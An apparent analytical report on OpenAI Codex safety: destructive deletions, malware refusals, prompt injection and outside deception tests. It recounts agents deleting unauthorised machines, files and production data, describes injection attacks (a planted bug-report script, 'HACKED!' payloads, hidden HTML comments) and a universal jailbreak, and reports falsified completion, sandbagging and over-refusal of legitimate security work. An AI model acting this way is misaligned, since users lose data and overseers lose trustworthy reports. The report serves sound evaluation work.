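| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 0.83 | – | – |

GPT-5.3-Codex did much better than GPT-5.2-Codex on the original test but worse on the long rollouts, where it preserved the user's work only 8% of the time. The original score is therefore a poor predictor of how an agent behaves when it cleans up after a long job. OpenAI has published no long-rollout results for the three earlier Codex models in the table. The missing results matter most for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI promoted for tasks lasting many hours.

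GPT-5.5 perfectly reverted its own changes about half the time, up from 18% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Its score for preserving the user's work rose only from 0.53 to 0.57, which means the user would still have lost some work in more than four out of ten of these rollouts.

The general models' scores in the table do not show whether coding training caused the original problem. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored almost the same as GPT-5.3-Codex on the original test, but by then OpenAI had trained the general model to protect users' work. A fair comparison would test GPT-5-Codex against the August 2025 version of GPT-5.

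#### Preserving the work and finishing the task

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI began to report a second score, the share of cases in which the model both finished the task correctly and overwrote nothing it should have kept. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 each scored 0.44. GPT-5.5 had avoided overwriting in 88% of cases, so in half of those it preserved the user's changes but did not complete the task correctly. OpenAI did not report this second score for the 2025 models. A model that was more cautious or gave up sooner might have scored better in November without being more useful.

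Sol scored 0.83 on avoidance alone, below GPT-5.5's 0.88. OpenAI trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid overwriting without the extra cautious prompting, while giving them more autonomy. If GPT-5.5 was still given that prompting when tested, the comparison is uneven, and Sol's trained behaviour may be no worse. But developers care about how the model and prompt perform together, and that combination did slightly worse than before.

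The smaller models in the GPT-5.6 family, Terra and Luna, scored 0.81 and 0.73 on avoidance, and 0.37 and 0.32 on the combined measure. OpenAI did not report these scores for the small Codex models of 2025. If size had a similar effect in 2025, GPT-5-Codex-Mini would have been more likely than GPT-5-Codex to overwrite a user's changes.

### Deletions in real use

The GPT-5.6 card also describes a case from within OpenAI, in which a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three named remote virtual machines (computers simulated in software on a server). Sol looked for the names in only one place and did not find them. According to OpenAI's published summary from its automated monitor, the model then chose three other machines without asking, killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed worktrees (working copies of a repository). It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one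 machine might be lost, and it stopped after the user objected.

OpenAI attributes misaligned behaviour in coding mainly to overeagerness and to the model reading instructions permissively, assuming it may do anything the user has not clearly prohibited. OpenAI has seen stronger effects when the system message emphasises persistence. The destructive-action test would probably not detect this failure, because it measures whether a model keeps changes that OpenAI has planted in the workspace. Here, the model had permission to delete some machines and assumed that the permission covered others.

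In tests of how well an automated monitor can detect destructive behaviour from a model's reasoning alone, the monitor did much better with Sol than with GPT-5.5, because Sol's reasoning was more explicit about planned deletions and reversions. OpenAI cautioned that this meant the behaviour was easier to see, not necessarily more frequent. A monitor could prevent the loss of files only if it checked the reasoning before the command ran.

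Outside OpenAI, developers complained of similar losses within a week of the model's release. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, collected three accounts:

- Joey Kudish said that the model finished his task correctly and then began a cleanup he had not requested. A wrong or incomplete path went to a subagent, a second agent working for the first, which started deleting files from his home directory. He recovered them from backups.
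- Bruno Lemos said that the model damaged a live production database. In his screenshot, the model admitted to having run destructive integration tests by mistake, which cleared the tables.
- Matt Shumer said that he lost almost all the files on his Mac. His screenshot showed the agent running `rm -rf`.

These are the users' own accounts, and nobody has confirmed that a single flaw caused the losses. Ticong does not say which program the model was running in. OpenAI noted in its August update that Codex offered GPT-5.6 Sol that summer, but other tools could have offered it too. The three reports also don't show how often such losses happen. An entry in a public incident database, OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), classifies the deletions as harm directly caused by an AI system. The entry relies on a news article, so it adds no independent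 confirmation.

None of the three accounts involves a Codex model from 2025, but they fit the danger OpenAI described that November. In each, the reported cause was a command that affected more than it should have. OpenAI had trained for a different situation, in which the user makes edits while the agent is working, and none of the accounts mentions such an edit.

Codex's default sandbox would normally have prevented the losses on the two personal computers, because it confines edits to the project folder. Shumer acknowledged that he was using full-access mode, which lets the agent run commands directly on the computer. Ticong does not report what access Kudish had given the model. She recommends making sensitive folders off-limits and requiring separate approval before an agent deletes files or resets a database.

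In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the rise to 0.88 but pointed out that 12% of the test remained. Since a handful of commands cause most of the serious trouble, he suggested a narrower safeguard, in which the model stops before running any of these commands and reconsiders whether it is necessary and what it might destroy. The user would not have to approve every deletion. He acknowledged that a model can delete files in many other ways, but argued that doing so would require an intent to get around the check.

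Lemos's account suggests that a model could also bypass the check by accident. A pause before `rm -rf` might have saved Shumer's files, but a test run cleared Lemos's database, and coding agents run tests many times a day.

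## Refusing to write malicious software

The first of the four risks OpenAI listed for Codex in May 2025 was its use to write malicious software. In this case the harm comes from the agent doing exactly what the user asked, whereas a developer who loses files to an agent had asked for something ordinary.

Harmful and legitimate programs often use the same techniques. OpenAI's example is low-level kernel engineering, which is work on the core of an operating system. An antivirus program has to see the files that other programs open, so its developers write kernel code that intercepts file operations. A rootkit can intercept the same operations to hide other malware's files. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems, write much the same attack code as criminals do.

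A model can fail by writing a rootkit or by refusing to help an antivirus developer. Making it more cautious reduces the first failure but tends to increase the second. OpenAI acknowledged both failures in May, writing that safeguards should not needlessly obstruct legitimate work.

### Training the models to tell requests apart

OpenAI already had policies and training data for refusing harmful requests in ChatGPT, such as requests for help making illegal drugs. It said these also led to refusals of related coding tasks, such as building a website to sell the drugs. For malware, OpenAI wrote a more detailed policy and created new training data. None of the three 2025 documents reproduces the policy, so outsiders cannot check which requests it prohibits.

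OpenAI built a synthetic pipeline to produce the training data, an automated process that generates prompts, pieces of code and configurations of the agent's environment. The code and environment can change what a request means. For example, "Make this start with the computer and run without a window" is a normal request in a repository for a backup tool, but it is a request for help with spyware if the repository holds a program that records a person's keystrokes and sends them to someone else.

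OpenAI then trained codex-1 to respond in one of three ways. It published no sample requests, so the examples here are only illustrations.

- **Refuse.** A user asks for a program that will lock a stranger's files and demand payment.
- **Give only context or defensive content.** A user asks for the code of a computer worm, and the model explains how administrators can detect one.
- **Help, without excessive refusal or hedging.** A user asks for software to encrypt a company's own backups.

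The training also included borderline cases and adversarial examples. OpenAI reused this approach for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

### The two monitors

For the launch of codex-1, OpenAI added two automated monitors to its existing program for detecting abuse. One looks for attempts to obtain forbidden malware-related content. The other checks whether a task breaks any of OpenAI's policies, as building a drug-selling website would. OpenAI calls both monitors "prompted", which normally means that a general language model follows written instructions to do the checking.

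A monitor can catch a request that the model wrongly accepted, but OpenAI gave no error rates for either monitor and did not say whether the monitors could stop a task or only flag it for later review.

The sandbox offers much less protection against the writing of malware. Without a network connection, codex-1 could not flood a website with traffic or break into a remote computer, but it could still write malware that the user could copy out of Codex and run elsewhere.

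### Near-perfect scores on a narrower test

OpenAI checked the training with a large synthetic benchmark of malware-related tasks, including ambiguous and dual-use requests, and with the golden set, a collection of test cases developed by its policy experts. In September and November, OpenAI reported results only for the golden set.

| Refusal rate (higher is better) | codex-1 | GPT-5-Codex | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
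|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic benchmark | 0.97 | – | – |
| Golden set | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A refusal rate is an odd measure for a benchmark that includes dual-use requests, because OpenAI trained the model to help with some dual-use requests. OpenAI may have counted only the requests the model should refuse, or it may have used "refusal" loosely to mean any response that followed the policy. If it counted every refusal as a success, part of codex-1's 0.97 score would come from turning away legitimate users.

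OpenAI did not explain why it stopped reporting the synthetic benchmark. Of the two benchmarks, it was the only one OpenAI described as including ambiguous requests, and codex-1 had scored slightly lower on it than on the other. The later models therefore have no published result on ambiguous requests, the hardest part of the problem.

The documents also give no malware score for o3, GPT-5 or GPT-5.1, or for codex-1 before the new training. If o3 would also have scored 0.98 on the golden set, the training added nothing that this test could detect. For false completion claims, OpenAI did publish a result from before the training.

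OpenAI also did not report how often the models refused legitimate requests. A model that always refused could score a perfect 1.00, as with the test on impossible tasks. OpenAI wrote that it had trained against excessive refusal, but these scores can't show whether it succeeded.

### How much a perfect score can show

GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could each have a failure rate above zero and still pass every case in the golden set. If a model fails a proportion p of such requests, and the cases are independent, its chance of passing all n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one at which a perfect result would happen only 5% of the time:

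(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is approximately

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

The true failure rate could therefore be as high as 3% with 100 cases, or 0.3% with 1,000. The difference matters because an attacker can ask more than once. At a 3% failure rate, 23 independent attempts would have about an even chance of producing at least one success.

OpenAI did not state the size of the golden set. If it scored each case once, as a pass or a fail, codex-1's score means the set had at least 40 cases, because one failure in a smaller set would give a score that rounds to 0.97 or less. For 40 cases, the limit is about 7%. If the set had more than 200 cases, a model could fail one and still get a score that rounds to 1.00.

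The improvement from 0.98 to 1.00 is also hard to interpret. With 100 cases for each model, it would mean two failures for codex-1 and none for GPT-5-Codex. If the two models were equally reliable and had two failures between them, codex-1 would have both about a quarter of the time by chance.

Even a large golden set would support the 3/n limit only for requests like those in the set. OpenAI's experts developed the cases, so the set isn't a random sample of what users ask for. OpenAI also did not state in its 2025 documents for these three models whether it kept the cases, or close variants, out of the training data.

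### From refusal to policy compliance

In December 2025, OpenAI changed the measure for GPT-5.2-Codex, reporting a policy compliance rate on test data that did not overlap with the training data. The evaluation was also broader, covering not only malware but also theft of passwords and other credentials, and chained exploitation, in which an attacker combines several weaknesses to get into a system. OpenAI also included general models in the comparison, including GPT-5.2 Thinking, the reasoning version of the parent model.

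| Policy compliance (higher is better) | On production data | On synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.921 | 0.939 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.966 | 0.993 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.866 | 0.930 |

OpenAI described GPT-5.2-Codex as slightly below GPT-5.2 Thinking, but the difference looks larger when expressed as failure rates. On production data, which comes from real use, GPT-5.2-Codex broke the policy in 7.9% of cases, compared with 3.4% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. On synthetic data, it broke the policy in 6.1% of cases, almost nine times the 0.7% rate for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

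OpenAI did not report the number of cases. With 100 cases per model, the gap on synthetic data would be about two standard errors and the gap on production data about 1.4, so chance could explain some of the difference. With 1,000 cases per model, chance could not easily explain either gap.

This comparison, which the three earlier documents did not include, suggests that coding training can weaken a model's compliance with the policy on cyber abuse. It does not show that GPT-5-Codex or GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had the same problem. But GPT-5.2-Codex's results are a reason not to treat the previous months' perfect scores as evidence that OpenAI had solved the problem. The golden set may have become too easy to reveal differences between models.

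OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.2-Codex had become minimally less helpful on benign cybersecurity requests and slightly less helpful on high-risk dual-use requests. It gave no figures and did not name the model it was comparing against. Still, it acknowledged that legitimate users might get less help, which the refusal rates could not measure.

### Three categories of request

OpenAI set out its distinctions more clearly in the February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, which divides requests by the help sought and the damage that help could do. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model for which OpenAI activated its safeguards for high cyber capability.

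| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk dual use | Educational or legitimate security work that could also support an attack | Help fully |
| High-risk dual use | Complex exploitation, vulnerability research by an agent, large-scale scanning | Give the most helpful answer possible without the high-risk information |
| Harmful actions | Working malware, credential theft or data theft aimed at other people's systems | Refuse, or steer towards something safer |

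OpenAI calls the middle response "safe completion". The card is not entirely consistent about when the model should use it. One passage describes a model trained to complete dual-use requests and to use safe completion or refusal for destructive actions. Another applies safe completion to high-risk dual-use requests, so a penetration tester could not tell from the card exactly how much help to expect.

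OpenAI built the new tests from production data and synthetic examples of situations that are rare in real use. The tests cover ordinary chats and longer agent tasks, with both legitimate and forbidden requests. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex complied with the policy more often than GPT-5.2-Codex and slightly less often than GPT-5.2 Thinking, while being more helpful on legitimate cybersecurity work. OpenAI described helpfulness separately, so it is unclear whether needlessly refusing a legitimate request lowers the compliance rate.

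At launch, OpenAI also introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a program that requires people who often need high-risk functions to verify their identity. This addresses a limit of any training based on the request alone, since the model can't reliably tell a defender from an attacker when both type the same words.

OpenAI also reported the accuracy of a new monitor on difficult examples labelled by experts. The monitor caught 77.8% of the high-risk or harmful user prompts, but only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged belonged in those categories. For the model's responses, the corresponding figures were 88.8% and 24.1%. OpenAI had deliberately favoured catching dangerous requests over avoiding false alarms, and it acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes block low-risk work. Because the test set was deliberately hard, these rates do not predict the share of false alarms in everyday use.

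### Tests by outside researchers

No outside group appears to have published a refusal rate on malicious coding requests for any of the three 2025 Codex models. The closest outside test of a Codex safeguard came with GPT-5.3-Codex, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a model with the new monitor switched on. According to OpenAI, the institute needed about 10 hours of manual work to develop a universal jailbreak, an input that defeats the safeguards across many requests. With up to 200 attempts per request, the jailbreak succeeded on 77.8% of a set of forbidden cyber requests that OpenAI supplied. Such results depend on the testers' skill and persistence, which a fixed set of test cases such as the golden set does not capture.

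*BountyBench* (2025) also provides some evidence about o3, codex-1's parent model. It tested agents on bug bounties, the rewards that organisations pay for finding flaws in their software. In Codex CLI, o3 refused 14.1% of the time and o4-mini 11.2%. In another agent program, o3 refused only 0.37% of the time.

*BountyBench* attributes the difference to Codex CLI's system prompt, which told the model to be safe and helpful and restricted what it could do. The tasks asked for a script demonstrating the flaw, and the model may have read this as a request for an attack. The instructions for the other agents made the legitimate purpose clearer. OpenAI did not describe the system prompt it used for the golden set, so its scores may not hold for the same models in other coding tools. Because bug-bounty work is legitimate, the 14.1% is closer to a rate of wrongful refusal than to a safety score.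 OpenAI's documents do not give a wrongful refusal rate.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured wrongful refusals among 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defended live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request therefore had a legitimate purpose, but the models refused 12.2% of them overall. They refused 34.3% of requests for malware analysis and 43.8% of requests for system hardening, which means closing weaknesses before an attacker can use them.

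Models refused 30.5% of requests containing words associated with attacks, such as "exploit", and 11.2% of other requests. They also refused more often when users said they had permission than when users did not. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation in *BountyBench*, where stating the purpose more clearly seemed to reduce refusals, although the two studies used different models and prompts.

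Campbell and colleagues did not test any Codex model or any model that a Codex model was built on. The only OpenAI model they tested was GPT-4o, from 2024, which refused 10.2% of the requests. Newer models may do better. They also counted vague or generic answers as refusals, which raises the total. Their concern about agents still applies to Codex. A person can rephrase a refused question, but an agent that meets a refusal halfway through a long job may leave a system exposed and still report that it has finished.

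Plenty of public collections of malicious-code requests could be used to fill the gap for Codex, though their quality is uneven. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed 13 of them, ranging from 100 to 12,662 prompts, and concluded that refusal rates from different collections are not comparable. None of the 13 included a standard statistic for how well judges agreed on what counted as a refusal. OpenAI published no such statistic for its golden set either.

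The review also separates requests for harmful code from requests for harmful knowledge, such as an explanation of how a keylogger (a program that secretly records typing) works. In an unpublished test of 13 coding models, Young and Moody found that every model refused requests for knowledge more often than requests for code, by 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. A coding agent should do the reverse, since working code is more immediately useful to an attacker than an explanation. If the golden set mixes the two types, a single refusal rate below 1.00 would not show which type the model had failed to refuse.

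Young and Moody (2026), in *Code as a Weapon*, sorted 6,675 prompts from eight collections to make this distinction possible. Five AI models judged each prompt, and a majority classed 4,748 as requests for code and 1,923 as requests for knowledge. These labels matched those from an earlier, entirely different panel on 94.45% of the 3,133 prompts that both panels had judged.

The prompt bank includes no results for any model, but researchers could run it on the Codex models still available. Because it collects harmful requests, they would also need legitimate ones, such as those the student defenders wrote, to measure how often a model wrongly refuses to help.

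## Resistance to prompt injection

A coding agent reads far more text than its user writes. To fix one bug, it may read source files, error messages, a README and a stranger's bug report, any of which can contain instructions to the agent. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants such instructions. Training a model to refuse malicious requests does little against this, because the user's own request is harmless.

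### How planted text becomes an instruction

A language model receives all its input as one long text. Markers in the text separate the system message, the user's request and the results of the model's own actions, such as the contents of a file it opened. But these markers don't prevent the model from acting on a command in a file as if the user had typed it.

OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a documentation page for Codex, gives an example of prompt injection in which a user asks Codex to fix a bug reported on GitHub and gives it a link to the report. In the report, an attacker claims that a short script produces an error and asks the reader to run it and provide the output. Codex runs the script, which sends the project's last commit message to the attacker's server. The request looks ordinary because people who report bugs often ask someone else to reproduce them.

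In all three documents, OpenAI said the agent could leak the user's code, introduce a backdoor (a hidden way into the software), or delete data on a computer or in a database.

Disabling network access stops the agent from sending code to an attacker. But the agent can still write a backdoor, because it has to be able to write code, and the user then has to find the backdoor in the diff.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

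OpenAI based its training against prompt injection for all three Codex models on a method called the instruction hierarchy. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that models are easy to hijack because they often give a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's instructions. Their ranking gives system messages the highest priority, followed by the user's messages, the model's own output, and text returned by tools.

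A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction that is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. For example, if a developer sets up a model as a car salesman and the user asks it to speak Spanish, the model should do both. If the lower-ranked instruction conflicts with a higher-ranked one or is unrelated to the task, the model should ignore it, or refuse if it has no other way to continue.

For injections in web pages, Wallace and colleagues created the training data in three steps:

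1. They took existing examples of a model searching the web and answering a question.
2. A second model, which they had trained with RL to confuse the first, added instructions to the search results, such as a request to include a certain link in the answer.
3. They trained the first model to give the answer it would have given if the added text had not been there.

The model therefore learns to ignore the attack and continue. This training does not teach it to warn anyone, so a user could remain unaware that a page or file contains an attack.

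Wallace and colleagues tried the method on GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that it made the model much more robust, even against kinds of attack they had left out of training. Robustness to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, although they had included no training data for them. But the training also made the model sometimes ignore or refuse harmless requests.

"The Instruction Hierarchy" treated every instruction found while browsing or using a tool as one to ignore. That assumption does not suit a coding agent, which has to follow some of the instructions it finds in files, such as the checks listed in AGENTS.md or the build steps in a README. The paper itself warns that a model that never obeyed lower-ranked text would be much worse at following instructions.

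OpenAI wrote that it created new training data for the coding environment and also gave codex-1 prompt-injection training used for some earlier models. It did not explain how the new data distinguishes a project's genuine instructions from planted ones, the hardest part of the problem for an agent like Codex.

### Opening the network

Codex-1 had no internet access while it worked, so according to OpenAI, an injection could come only from the connected repository, its dependencies or the environment the user had set up. These sources still include a good deal of text written by strangers, because most projects depend on other people's packages.

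The restriction was absolute for 18 days. Willison (2025), in *Codex agent internet access*, recorded Sam Altman's announcement on 3 June that Codex in the cloud could now go online. Access was off by default, and Altman urged people to read about the risks. OpenAI later explained that an agent may need access to install a package the user overlooked during setup. Users can choose which sites to allow for each project, and OpenAI advises them to allow only trusted sites and "safe HTTP methods", which fetch information without changing anything on the server.

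By September, Codex also ran on users' own machines, where it could make network calls and search the web. In the GPT-5-Codex addendum, OpenAI acknowledged that this gives attackers more ways to reach the model, and listed websites, documentation and search results as new sources of untrusted text. An attacker can now put malicious text on a web page that the agent is likely to look up, without having to get it into the user's project or one of its packages.

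An open connection also gives an attacker a way to take data out. OpenAI leaves the network off by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex in the cloud also removes secrets, such as passwords and access keys, before the agent starts work, so an injected agent cannot leak them. OpenAI labels the network setting "Elevated risk", a term it uses for features with risks that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address.

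### What the scores measure

To test the training, OpenAI built a set of injection attacks for the Codex environment and measured how often the model ignored them during coding tasks. Codex-1, in May, and GPT-5-Codex, in September, both scored 0.98, though the models' exposure to such attacks had grown in between. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 1.00.

OpenAI described two types of attack and indicated that there were others. One is meant to make the model stop its current task, and the other to make it do something specific in a later step, such as giving "HACKED!" as its final answer.

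The word "HACKED!" is convenient for a test because it is harmless and easy for a grader to find, but how well the results predict leaked code or a backdoor is less clear. A request to print that word has no plausible place in a software project, so a model may ignore it more readily than a bug report with a script to run. But a model might also print a harmless word and still refuse to send the user's code to a stranger. OpenAI gave no separate results for leaks, backdoors or deleted data, so the scores don't show which effect is larger.

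The documents give no indication that the attacks adapt to the model. A real attacker can reword a failed attempt and try again, whereas a fixed set tests the model only against attacks that OpenAI had already thought of. A model might also do very well on this test by ignoring AGENTS.md altogether, and OpenAI did not report whether its models still followed legitimate instructions in files.

Even a score of 0.98 leaves a sizeable risk for an agent that meets many attacks. If each attack fails 98% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is

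1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

or about 64%. Because OpenAI rounded the score, the true rate could lie anywhere between 0.975 and 0.985, which would put the result between about 53% and 72%. The chance passes one half at the 35th attack.

Most coding tasks probably involve no attack, so this does not predict an ordinary user's risk. It also assumes that attacks succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful. Suppose that 2% of attacks always work on the model and the rest never do. Fifty copies of a failing attack would then do no harm, but an attacker who found a working one could use it every time, against every user of the same model. In that case, the average success rate matters less than the difficulty of finding a working attack, which OpenAI's test did not measure.

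As with the golden set, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could still have a failure rate above zero despite its perfect score, and we can't tell how high that rate might be without the number of cases. A model that fails on average once in 200 attacks would have a 78% chance of a perfect score on a test of 50.

### The parent models faced different tests

None of the three Codex documents gives a prompt injection score for a parent model. A full comparison would require using the GPT-5 and o3 results in the GPT-5 system card and checking whether those tests match the Codex test. OpenAI's other cards have related results, but from different tests.

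According to OpenAI's system card for o3, the model correctly followed the instruction hierarchy in 86% of conflicts between developer and user messages, 86% between system and developer messages, and 79% between system and user messages. All of these messages came from parties entitled to instruct the model. The tests didn't involve commands in files or web pages, so the results can't be compared with codex-1's score of 0.98.

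OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the card for GPT-5.2, reports prompt injection results for GPT-5.1 Thinking, the reasoning model closest to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.811 on attacks inserted into simulated email connectors and 0.996 on attacks inserted into function calls, which are requests a model makes to outside software. Neither test involved a repository, so the results can't show whether the Codex training improved on the general model's resistance.

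The same model ignored almost every attack in one setting and let through nearly one in five in another, so a high score on one kind of text is a poor guide to scores on other kinds. OpenAI acknowledged that both tests used data split off from its training data, so they didn't show how the models would handle new attacks. It wrote that the results overstate robustness because it could only test attacks it already knew about. OpenAI gave no similar warning about the Codex scores, although it had also created both the injection training data and the test for Codex. It did not say how much the two overlapped.

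A stronger attack can produce a very different result. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026), summarising earlier research, reports that injections written by a model trained with RL succeeded 72% of the time against GPT-5, which had instruction-hierarchy training, and 98% against the older GPT-4o. These figures are second-hand and were not measured on Codex, but GPT-5-Codex is derived from GPT-5, and OpenAI used the same general approach to protect both.

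### The missing account for GPT-5.2-Codex

The last prompt injection score OpenAI reported for its 2025 Codex models was 1.00. In the introduction to the December 2025 GPT-5.2-Codex addendum, OpenAI promised details of its safety training for prompt injections, but the section on model-specific mitigations covers only cyber abuse and destructive actions and gives no injection score.

The promise repeats a sentence from the November card with only the model's name changed, so it may be left over from that document. OpenAI may have dropped the test because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had reached the top of the scale, leaving no room to measure improvement. The addendum doesn't contain a harder test. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* cites the addendum as documenting a remaining vulnerability to injection, but OpenAI's passages on the sandbox and network access only mention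 injection as a risk.

### Attacks by outside researchers

Two months later, outside researchers published *Skill-Inject* (2026), which tested attacks placed in skill files (files of instructions for a particular kind of job). The attacks succeeded more than 65% of the time against GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini and GPT-5.2-Codex.

This is consistent with OpenAI's 1.00, because a skill file is supposed to contain instructions, so the model has to judge whether each one belongs there. Some of the added instructions would be reasonable in the right circumstances, so the researchers also tried either warning the models about them or saying they were legitimate. The warning made some models safer but had minimal effect on the Max model. The two tests suggest that the model was good at ignoring commands that were clearly out of place but bad at questioning commands from sources it had reason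 to trust.

Three later studies tested Codex with newer general models. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) also used attacks involving skills. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) used poisoned repositories and varied how the user worded the request. *CARI* (2026) introduced its attacks while the agent was working. The table gives the attack success rates, alongside results from another agent program. The *Beyond the Payload* rates are for the baseline wording.

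| Study | Location of the attack | Success against Codex | Success against another agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SkillSafetyBench* | Skills | GPT-5.5: 42% (65 of 155) | Claude Code with Opus 4.6: 14% (21 of 155) |
| *Beyond the Payload* | Configuration file | GPT-5.4: 31.0%; GPT-5.5: 25.0% | OpenCode with GPT-5.4: 17.1% |
| *Beyond the Payload* | Test file | GPT-5.4: 51.3%; GPT-5.5: 45.0% | OpenCode with GPT-5.4: 11.8% |
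| *CARI* | Text introduced at run time | GPT-5.4-mini: 61.3% | mini-swe-agent with GPT-5.4-mini: 84.7% |

The researchers designed these attacks to work, so the rates are not estimates of everyday risk. The program around a model greatly affects how safely it behaves. GPT-5.4-mini was safer in Codex than in mini-swe-agent, a much simpler program, but GPT-5.4 was less safe in Codex than in OpenCode. The figures from *Beyond the Payload* appear to rest on about 40 runs each, so chance would typically shift them by up to 8 percentage points. That is too small to explain the difference of almost 40 points on test files.

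Codex also rarely warned the user about the attacks in test files. With the baseline wording, *Beyond the Payload* reported warnings in 10.3% of runs with GPT-5.4 and 2.5% with GPT-5.5, compared with about a third of runs when the attack was in a configuration file.

In *CARI*, success rates on Codex varied sharply by type of attack, so a single average can mislead. Attempts to collect the machine's IP address or clear the agent's execution history always succeeded, while attempts to change file permissions or add a false login key always failed. The failed attacks explicitly mentioned security-sensitive commands or paths, so Codex may have been reacting to suspicious wording rather than the attack's aim. Clearing the history is a particular problem for OpenAI's safeguards because the company relies on users to review a record of what the agent did.

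*SkillSafetyBench* attributed 44 of the 65 successful attacks on Codex to the model adopting the bad instruction as part of its job, and only 6 to how it then carried out the work. The study also found that in 45 of the 65, the program had mixed text from different sources in a way that helped the attack. Both findings point to the problem the instruction hierarchy was meant to solve, which is knowing who gave each instruction.

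A public competition produced much lower rates. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), by researchers from Gray Swan AI, Meta and other organisations, reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in coding and two other settings. About 3% of attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.5% against the most resistant model to 8.5% against the least resistant. These rates are averages over all attempts, including participants' failed experiments, while the higher rates above come from attacks that researchers had prepared in advance.

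### Newer models and real attacks

OpenAI has since published more detailed results for its general models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes an August update to the GPT-5.6 card, which covers tests using attacks generated by GPT-Red, a model OpenAI built to find weaknesses automatically. Attacks sent directly through chat succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. The attacks that matter for a coding agent are those hidden in emails, web pages, code repositories and similar material. These succeeded 3.77% of the time on average against Sol, about 75 times the rate for direct attacks, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

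Luna did best of the three in that test but worst in another. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) collected 43 real attacks from GitHub and replayed them against five models, using harmless imitation tools. Luna complied with 8 of the 43 (19%), while the other four models, including Terra, never complied. Two of those 8 attacks came from issues in OpenAI's public Codex repository, and in one Luna contacted the attacker's address and printed details of its environment.

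Seven of the eight successful attacks targeted agents that sort incoming bug reports and so routinely read text from strangers. On Luna, 4 of 8 attempts to forge the agent's verdict succeeded, as did 4 of 19 attempts to steal secrets. Each model responded only once to each attack, so the four models that resisted might fail on a second try. Still, the result suggests that the attacks now on GitHub are cruder than those researchers write.

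The study also tested a defence that doesn't depend on the model. The attackers had hidden their instructions in HTML comments, parts of a page's source that browsers don't display. Removing these comments before the agent read the page stopped every attack, but it also removed legitimate instructions that project maintainers had put there for agents.

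## Outside tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for deception and cheating

Of the three documents, only the November card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max includes outside evaluations of deception. The May addendum referred readers to the card for o3, which Apollo Research had tested that April. But Apollo's *A Science of Scheming*, which lists its evaluations for system cards, has no entry for codex-1 or GPT-5-Codex.

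Apollo tests AI models for developers before release and has worked with OpenAI on training models not to scheme. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) mainly measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, to judge whether such agents could become dangerous. Apollo was looking for deception, whereas METR found evidence of cheating while measuring something else.

### What Apollo looked for

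Scheming means covertly pursuing a goal that the model's developers or users did not give it. Apollo usually tests for "in-context" scheming, in which the model learns from the test material both a goal and that the goal conflicts with what the developers want. For example, the model's instructions might set the goal, and a file it opens later might reveal the conflict.

Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. Apollo had caught GPT-5 doing this to avoid having its capabilities removed. Reward hacking is getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, as when a coding agent rewrites a failing test so it passes. A reward hack doesn't require a long-term plan, but an agent that reports the task as done after such a hack has also deceived its user.

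According to OpenAI, Apollo tested the release version (the "locked checkpoint") of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for deception, in-context scheming and the ability to sabotage work. Apollo also tested the model with compaction, which condenses its history during long tasks, on every task configuration where at least one earlier run had exceeded 100,000 tokens (the word fragments a model processes). Performance improved slightly overall but got worse in some settings.

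Compaction could affect honesty as well as ability. An agent might report success if condensing its history removed the record of a failed test. OpenAI wrote that scaffolding, the program around the model, did not significantly affect deception rates, but it did not say whether this included the runs with compaction.

### Comparable to GPT-5, with exceptions

Apollo concluded that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was about as able and inclined to scheme as other recent models, including GPT-5. Like them, it sometimes falsified data, pretended to have finished tasks, broke rules or denied what it had done. Apollo thought the model probably could not cause catastrophic harm through scheming.

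GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's rates of covert deception were broadly comparable to GPT-5's, with "notable exceptions in specific tasks". In those tasks, Apollo found elevated rates of falsified task completion and strategic sandbagging, which it said "may indicate a greater propensity for reward-hacking behaviors compared to GPT-5".

OpenAI published no rates, task names or sample sizes for these findings, so it is unclear how large an increase "elevated" describes or how many tasks produced the exceptions. Apollo's own short summary mentions feigned completion but not the exceptions.

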